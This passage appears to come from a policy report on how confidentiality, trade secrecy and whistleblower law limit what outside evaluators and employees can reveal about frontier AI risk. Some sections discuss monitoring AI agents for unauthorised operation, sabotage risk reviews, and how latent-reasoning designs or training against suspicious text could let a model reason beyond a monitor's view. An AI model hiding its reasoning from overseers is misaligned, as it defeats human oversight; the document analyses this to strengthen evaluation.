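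The gap remained in November. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California presented new recommendations as a way to close it. According to *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order a dangerous model shut down. These measures would go well beyond SB 53, but the legislature would have to pass most of them.

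Meanwhile, the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order that discourages such laws and directs the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "outrageous" for Washington to do nothing while telling the states to do nothing too (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

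Wiener thinks SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that transparency alone is not enough to address risks that developers themselves say are growing. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is closer to Wiener and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

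The choice matters more at the federal level, because a national law could prevent states from going further. If Congress copied SB 53 and overrode state laws, the bill's trade-secret exemption would apply nationwide, and no state could try Hattingh's remedies. If Congress overrode state laws without adding its own disclosure duty, developers would no longer have to publish their risk tests anywhere in the United States.

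## Outside evaluators bound by confidentiality

The disclosure laws mostly let a developer describe its own test results. An outside evaluator can check that description against the company's internal records. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. Both must promise to protect the company's secrets, so how much the public learns depends on what the promise covers.

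### From contract to publication

Before an evaluation, the developer and the evaluator sign a contract that sets out what the evaluator may see and publish. Hardly any law yet requires a developer to give an evaluator access, so the developer can refuse or choose someone else. Reuters has seen contract language that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

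Developers have good reason to want some confidentiality, because an evaluator that works with several of them could carry one company's secrets to another. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

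The developer can also limit the evaluators' access. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with 10 business days of access through Anthropic's API. After the July attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. They had no power to demand the transcripts and might have finished without them if they hadn't noticed the gaps.

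After testing, the evaluator writes a draft and the developer reviews it. A developer with a right of approval can block the whole report, including an unwelcome verdict. A developer with only a right of redaction can remove passages, which may have much the same effect if the contract makes everything the evaluator learned confidential. For the Opus 5.5 evaluation, METR wrote the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text, so either could have blocked it.

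Readers of an evaluator's report need to know whether anything has been removed. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in an online discussion. They covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions. If an evaluator's contract forbids this kind of disclosure, readers can't tell a complete report from one that the company has cut.

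### What METR says about its own reports

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the most candid description of these arrangements. It assessed whether AI agents inside companies could start running without permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies decided which non-public information it could disclose.

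None of the four companies had a right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a real improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But they could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it says it left out some interesting supporting details without telling readers where.

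A company could also leave silently at any point before it approved any of its non-public information for publication. Readers know which four companies stayed, but they can't tell whether a fifth joined and then withdrew. As in Dye's model of silence, a company that left after a worrying result would look like one that was never involved. METR may have had to offer this option to get anyone to join a pilot, but it makes the list of participants less informative.

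METR also admits that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and objected only to fairly serious redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. A careful evaluator might drop a weak claim anyway, but readers get less help judging which company is safest than the evidence might have allowed.

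METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports work differently. Anthropic writes an argument that its models pose little risk, and METR criticises it. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the report with and without its redactions and asked METR to comment on them publicly. METR considered four things:

- what kind of information Anthropic had removed and how much;
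- whether its stated reasons were sound;
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the status of some internal research. Anthropic marked each one where it occurred, and METR agreed that the details could plausibly help competitors. However, METR recommended summarising some redacted evidence about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model. The final report then said that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in computing power, but didn't include the figure.

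The review also improved the report before it was published. METR's earlier draft listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. The public knows about the earlier problems only because METR disclosed the numbers.

Confidentiality hasn't prevented METR from publicly disagreeing with Anthropic. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report had no specific redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, but METR also drew on non-public evidence from its earlier review of a different Anthropic report. For that review, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version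 and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

### The negotiations of autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether each developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

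Evaluators published their minimum conditions in September, in a letter that more than 200 researchers signed. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord later that month did not settle these terms.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been less generous in private negotiations. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, the companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Two proposed remedies were to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to bar anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but employees may say less to an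 evaluator while a colleague is watching, and evaluators who know only one company will find it harder to judge whether its practices are unusual.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly changed. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it confirmed part of the story, saying it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

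METR publicly proposed terms on 14 October, including private interviews with staff and openness about redactions. The next day Anthropic announced three tiers of access, which Reuters describes:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval; Anthropic may redact, and evaluators may publicly challenge the redactions |
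| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in a few defined categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

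The exception for privileged information could keep METR from seeing the most thorough account of a security breach at Anthropic. Companies often have their lawyers commission the investigation of a breach, partly to keep the resulting report out of later lawsuits. If Anthropic did this, it would have a legitimate reason to withhold the report from METR, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can end the privilege.

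SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Details of tests in this area can be dangerous to publish, so Anthropic has good reason to check the text, but a right of approval also covers SecureBio's conclusions. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review.

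### The first reports since October

On 22 October METR and Redwood published a summary of a pilot review at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site and that the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The published summary is broad, and OpenAI had the right to redact it.

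The evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. This is hard to reconcile with the standard practice OpenAI had described to Reuters, although the pilot took place two months earlier. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a better test of what redaction does to a report. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR internal training measurements and test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have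 surprised them.

METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

The most useful result may have come from comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed in a way that readers of the public version alone could not have known. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it said it was plausible that the overall figure was above 2. Brinsa reports that one indicator in the private version implied a figure of 1.97, and that METR thought "roughly two" would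 have been more informative than "less than two". METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but said the company's models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

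Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports his defence that the details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. Bostrom would probably have some sympathy with the second reason. But the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the newsletter thezvi complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The public therefore learned how fast Anthropic was going but not much about what might slow it down, which a government would need to know to plan ahead.

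McCandlish also said this work was separate from the embedded evaluations Amodei had promised. It doesn't show how Anthropic will use the narrower redaction rights it accepted in October.

| METR's work | What the developer could do to the text | What METR could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Redact non-public information, or withdraw early | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
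| Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Redact a broad summary | No redactions without OpenAI's agreement |
| Claude Opus 5.5 evaluation | Review and edit the summary | That Anthropic had this right |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Embedded team at Anthropic | Redact within defined categories | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified |

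### When the evidence of risk is the trade secret

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can include what developers consider crucial intellectual property. Model architecture is one example.

A developer can have another model read a reasoning model's written working for signs of deception, but how much the text reveals depends partly on the reasoning model's architecture. An ordinary language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. If a line of thought needs more steps than that, the model has to write some of it down. In 2024 researchers at Meta described a design called Coconut, which feeds the model's internal numbers back into it in place of a written token. Such a model can reason for many steps without writing anything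 a monitor could read.

Developers might want a design like this because it carries more information from one step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits (log₂ 100,000). A list of 10,000 internal numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could carry up to 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as much. A model would probably use only a small part of that capacity, but even that could be a large advantage.

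Suppose a developer gets such a design to work at the frontier and keeps it secret. An evaluator who examines the architecture finds that the monitor misses much of the model's reasoning. If she publishes the reason, rivals learn that the design works, which may save them months of experiments. If she publishes only that the model's written reasoning is an unreliable record, the public still gets the warning. Rivals would learn less, because the unreliability could have other causes. For example, the developer might have penalised suspicious-looking text in training, so that the model learned not to write it.

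She could therefore protect most of the secret and still tell the public about the risk, but only if she saw the architecture. Accounts of METR's October terms differ on whether METR can see it. Reuters reports that architecture is off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists "certain model architecture details" among the things Anthropic can redact. If METR can see those details, it can say whether its conclusion depends on them, even if it can't publish them. Otherwise, it can only say that it didn't examine them.

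An evaluator without access to the architecture has two weaker options. She can give the model hard problems and forbid it to write anything before answering. If it solves problems that need many steps, it can reason unseen, though this doesn't show how much it does so in normal use. She can also ask the developer for written assurances. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic about training pressures that might make its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and used a checklist to confirm other assumptions behind its assessment. METR couldn't publish the checklist answers, so the public has to trust METR, which has to trust Anthropic.

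In lawsuits over software, a judge can let an outside expert read a rival's source code on a locked computer, under an order that forbids using it for anything else. A developer could let one or two evaluators examine its architecture under similar terms. They would report only whether its models can pass information between steps without writing it down. Even a "yes" would reveal something to rivals, so the developer might reasonably object to publishing the answer, but that would not justify withholding it from the evaluators.

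### The comparison with bank examiners and auditors

Amodei cited the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) examines national banks, and its examiners work full-time inside the largest ones. Public companies also need a private firm to audit their accounts.

| | METR at Anthropic | OCC bank examiner | Financial auditor |
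|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | The OCC | A committee of the company's board |
| Who pays | Mostly donors | The bank, through compulsory fees | The company |
| Power to see records | What Anthropic agreed to | A legal right to all the bank's affairs | No direct power, but it can refuse to approve the accounts |
| What the public sees | A report with redactions | Very little | A short opinion, but not the evidence |

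METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Financial auditors have a more obvious conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading.

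But METR depends on the companies for access, which donors can't provide. Gyges argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also doubts METR's independence, because some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. He points out that some personal relationships would require accountants to withdraw from an audit. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties itself, but they are still a conflict of interest.

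A bank can't send its examiners away, and federal law lets it give them privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A publicly traded company can dismiss its financial auditor, but it must announce the dismissal within four business days and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. A similar disclosure rule could help AI evaluators. It would stop a developer from quietly ending an evaluation because it disliked the findings, though it would not give evaluators any new access.

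Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that large banks have whole teams of examiners. In 2012 the OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, or one for every 4,000 of the bank's roughly 260,000 employees. At that ratio, METR's six people would cover 24,000 employees, and Anthropic almost certainly has far fewer. Krell still has a point about the volume of material, since a developer's AI agents can produce far more records than its staff do. But more examiners might not be enough, since those at JPMorgan failed to prevent the "London Whale" trades, which lost the bank about $6 billion that year.

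The banking model is also more secretive than METR's. Examiners' reports are confidential, and a bank can't publish them even if it wants to. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, and its depositors didn't know about them. The Federal Reserve had the power to make the bank change but used it too slowly. If governments adopted this model unchanged for AI, evaluators would gain the power to demand secrets, but the public might learn less than it now does from METR.

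Investors can rely on a financial audit without seeing the auditor's working papers. They have some reason to trust the opinion because auditors follow common standards, shareholders can sue them, and a national board inspects their work. Nobody has a comparable right to inspect METR's redacted evidence. Letting a second evaluator examine it in confidence would help remedy this without revealing anything to rivals, as publishing it would.

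### Whether the law gives auditors more power

Under the Illinois law that began as SB 315, the yearly auditor can see unredacted documents even if the developer claims trade secrecy. This right covers only what the developer put in its published documents. In the earlier example of a biological weapons test, seeing the unredacted summary would not by itself give the auditor the 50-page report. The auditor also can't overrule the developer's redactions to the audit report, so the right doesn't help it disclose the secrets it learns.

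Two California bills take other approaches. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. A certifier could not force a developer to reveal a trade secret, but it could refuse to certify a developer that withheld one, much as a financial auditor can refuse to approve a company's accounts. This would work only if developers valued the legal defence enough to share their secrets with a certifier. Developers might also look for the certifier that asked the fewest questions, so the attorney general would have to be willing to revoke lax certifiers' licences.

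The version of AB 1405 that the California Assembly passed in 2025 would set up a public register of AI auditors and let people report auditors' misconduct. This could make it harder for a developer to hire an unqualified or dishonest auditor, but it would not help a good auditor get documents that a client refuses to hand over.

Federal proposals have mostly avoided giving private auditors such powers. The VET AI Act, introduced in the Senate in 2024, would have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluations. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy information about their most advanced models on request, including their code and weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. A trade-secret claim would be a poor reason to refuse,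 but the power would belong to the department and not to an outside evaluator such as METR.

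## Employees as a source of information

Outside evaluators see only what their contracts allow, often for only a few days, while a staff researcher may know which tests the company skipped and how its leaders reacted to test results. When methods are secret, employees are often the only people who can compare a company's claims with its conduct. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law article by Katyal, quotes figures showing that employee tips led to nearly 40% of initial fraud detections and internal audits to 16.5%. Employee tips may account for a smaller share of detections in AI, because fraud is easier to recognise as wrong than a hasty safety test.

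Employees can also deter misconduct without reporting anything. In the earlier example, skipping safety tests was profitable for a company unless the chance of discovery was above 10%. Suppose each employee who knows about the decision has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. If five know, the chance of discovery is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), so the company still gains by skipping the tests. If a sixth knows, the chance rises to 11.4% and the company does better to run them. If fear lowers each employee's chance of exposing the decision to 1%, 11 employees have to know before the chance of discovery passes 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show that deterrence depends on both how many employees know and how safe they feel.

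### Confidentiality and the events of 2024

Employees' confidentiality agreements usually cover more than trade secrets. A test result alone may not qualify as a trade secret, but revealing it can still breach an employee's contract. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements and threatened to cancel their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument against secret AGI appeared earlier, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press reports and released former employees from the agreements.

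That July it emerged that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained about the company to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. They alleged that its agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators, and to waive any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the agency. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

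In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to silence concerns about risk, and to let staff raise those concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted employees to be free to criticise in public, provided they protected trade secrets. This exemption made the letter easier for a company to accept, but it did not resolve cases where the danger lies in the secret method itself. The signatories dealt with this only partly, by asking companies not to retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

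### Who may tell what to whom

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court, but gives whistleblowers immunity under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b). A person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosures in court filings made under seal. Katyal notes that it does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, watchdog groups or the public. It also does not stop a company from firing the person who made the report.

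California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain dangers or violations, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate that the company has broken the act. She has the same protection if she reports that she reasonably believes the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism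 that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act. Someone who follows its rules is not liable for revealing a trade secret. She may go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger.

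| Recipient | US trade-secret immunity | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or internal investigator | Not covered, but rarely a breach of secrecy | Yes | Yes |
| Public authority | Yes, about a suspected violation of law | Attorney general and federal authorities | Yes, about a breach of EU law |
| Her own lawyer | Yes, about a suspected violation of law | Not named | Not a reporting channel |
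| Outside evaluator | No | No | Not a reporting channel |
| Journalist | No | No | Only under the conditions for going public |

Most of these protections depend on a suspected breach of law, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. The right-to-warn signatories made this complaint in 2024, when hardly any law governed frontier models. Disclosure laws have since narrowed the gap indirectly. California law now prohibits large developers from ignoring their own safety frameworks, so an employee who reports that a developer did so is reporting a violation and can use the federal immunity. A danger that the framework does not mention may still fall outside the immunity.

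A federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill would protect employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category would cover some lawful conduct.

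The bill offers no financial reward, which may matter less than it seems. Katyal describes surveys in which Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked some 2,000 employees how they would react to a company defrauding the government. Feldman and Lobel concluded that money may be unnecessary, or even counterproductive, when people already find the conduct morally offensive. Someone with $2 million in equity probably needs protection from loss more than a reward.

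In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to investigate technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), but it is unclear what they will do about AI.

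### An engineer with a dangerous test result

Suppose an engineer in California maintains the software that a large developer uses to test its models. She finds a logged test in which a model gave an untrained person workable help with a biological weapon. The company has since released the model and wrote in its published summary that the model crossed no danger threshold. Her manager tells her the test was faulty, but she isn't convinced.

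She could tell a regulator. A materially false summary would violate SB 53, so she can give the result to the attorney general in confidence without liability under trade-secret law. SB 53 might not protect her job, because someone who maintains test software may not count as responsible for assessing risk. But California also has a general law protecting employees who report suspected violations to the government, which would probably help her. A sensible first step is to see a lawyer, and the same trade-secret immunity covers what she tells the lawyer in confidence.

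She should be careful about what she takes. The immunity doesn't excuse breaking into files. In a 2007 case under another whistleblower law, a federal court said the law did not authorise disgruntled employees to "pilfer a wheelbarrow" full of proprietary documents. The log and the published summary may be enough to show the contradiction without the training recipe.

If the company has not released the model and its next confidential summary to the state isn't due yet, it may not have broken any law. In that case, the trade-secret immunity doesn't apply. SB 53 could still protect a covered employee who reported a catastrophic danger, but it might not protect this engineer.

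An outside evaluator would be better able than most officials to judge whether the test was faulty. If the company has told its staff to talk to the evaluator, as Anthropic has with METR, the employee can do so within the limits the company has set. Otherwise, none of the American laws described here protects her, and the evaluator's contract may keep it from publishing what she says.

The employee could inform the public fastest by going to a journalist, but this would also carry the greatest legal risk for her. She could limit the harm by revealing only that an internal test contradicts the summary, and withholding the model's answers. That would weaken a trade-secret claim against her, though she would probably still be breaking her confidentiality agreement. American law therefore encourages her to report to officials, who may need expert help to understand the result, rather than to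 the people who could best judge or publicise it.

### The OpenAI dismissals of 2026

A dispute at OpenAI that autumn centred on contact with outside evaluators. On 1 October the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research in their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation, was trying to get developers to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Wang had helped start a campaign to slow, or "pace", frontier development.

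*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more capable but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation. According to Balesni, its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, of passing on the information. They asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

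OpenAI says in a statement, reproduced by Financial Express, that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It says the investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company had not approved Signal for such conversations, but says this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

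The researchers deny leaking anything and call the stated reasons pretextual. Each reports a different explanation:

- Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job.
- Balesni says it told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from what he shared.
- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that she reported the mistake immediately.

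An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies being The Information's source.

By late October OpenAI had not said publicly what information the three had mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. The public also doesn't know who spoke to The Information, or whether other employees had done similar things and kept their jobs. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information rule while doing honest safety work. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but they also remove evidence that might have cleared him or confirmed the company's suspicions.

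Outsiders can learn little from OpenAI's denial. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out that a company that had retaliated would have strong reasons not to admit it. A company with good grounds for its actions might also say little, to protect its employees' privacy or its secrets. Staff have a reason for doubt in OpenAI's history, though that history doesn't settle the question. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers.

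A lawsuit could bring out more evidence. SB 53 would help the researchers if they could show that raising concerns with managers contributed to their dismissal, but not if they were dismissed for talking to METR or Greenblatt, because the law does not protect disclosures to either.

In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that 20 House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at the end of October to protect whistleblowers.

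### Whistleblowing as a counterweight to trade secrecy

Katyal argues that whistleblowing can partly compensate for trade secrecy. She writes about discriminatory software, but her reasoning applies more widely. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's claim to a trade secret is valid without seeing the information, and showing it to them may destroy the secret. An employee who already knows the information can take it to an official or a lawyer. Both have duties of confidentiality, so someone can investigate without rivals learning the secret. Knowing that an employee might do this may also make the company more careful.

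One of her examples is Volkswagen, which hid software in its diesel cars that made them run more cleanly during emissions tests. The secrecy of the code helped the company deceive regulators for years, but outside researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without needing an insider. Outsiders cannot run an equivalent test on a model that a developer uses only internally, so the case for protecting employees is stronger there.

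The main objection is that such protection invites leaks. An employee who expects to lose her job could collect documents hoping to find a violation, and she may be wrong about what is illegal. Katyal also acknowledges that companies may respond by showing their secrets to fewer people. In the calculation above, cutting the number who know from six to five was enough to make skipping the tests worthwhile, so badly designed protection could make discovery less likely.

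Leaks can also damage the trust people need to speak candidly. A researcher may hesitate to write "I think this model is dangerous" if a colleague might send the message to a reporter, and managers may stop inviting critics to meetings. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". But dismissals can also silence people when the reasons are unclear. Wang said she feared that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on" (The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*).

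The objection is strongest against a general right to publish and weakest against confidential reports to people who can keep a secret. Lobel would have employees report internally first and go outside the company if it doesn't respond, which gives managers a chance to correct mistakes before anyone else hears of them. Legislators could also add approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients. Katyal's argument for officials and lawyers would largely apply to evaluators too if the law gave them an equally firm duty of confidentiality. Developers would reasonably worry about evaluators who work with several competitors, so the protection might have to exclude the details of a model's architecture, including some of what Balesni wanted to discuss.

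## Telling the government in confidence

A developer can tell officials about a danger on terms that keep the information from rivals and the public. In the earlier example of the biological weapons test, government specialists who saw the model's answers could alert the people who watch for outbreaks and ask the company to delay the release. They could order a delay only if a law allowed it.

A developer loses much less by disclosing a method confidentially than by publishing it. In the earlier model, a training method was worth 77 as a secret, with a leakage rate of 0.5 a year. If an agency also holds the method and leaks it once in 20 years on average, the rate rises to 0.55 and the value falls to 74. If the agency leaks once in five years on average, the value falls to 67, while immediate publication reduces it to zero. So the developer has little commercial reason to object to disclosure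 unless the agency is careless. The calculation counts only the developer's losses, and other people could lose far more if an AI model's answers or weights leaked.

When a developer tells the government something in confidence, the public can't check the information itself. It has to trust the developer to tell officials everything and the officials to act on it, and it may never learn that there was anything to act on. Depositors at Silicon Valley Bank were in this position before the bank failed.

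### What officials can demand

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to report their training plans and safety test results to the US Commerce Department. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

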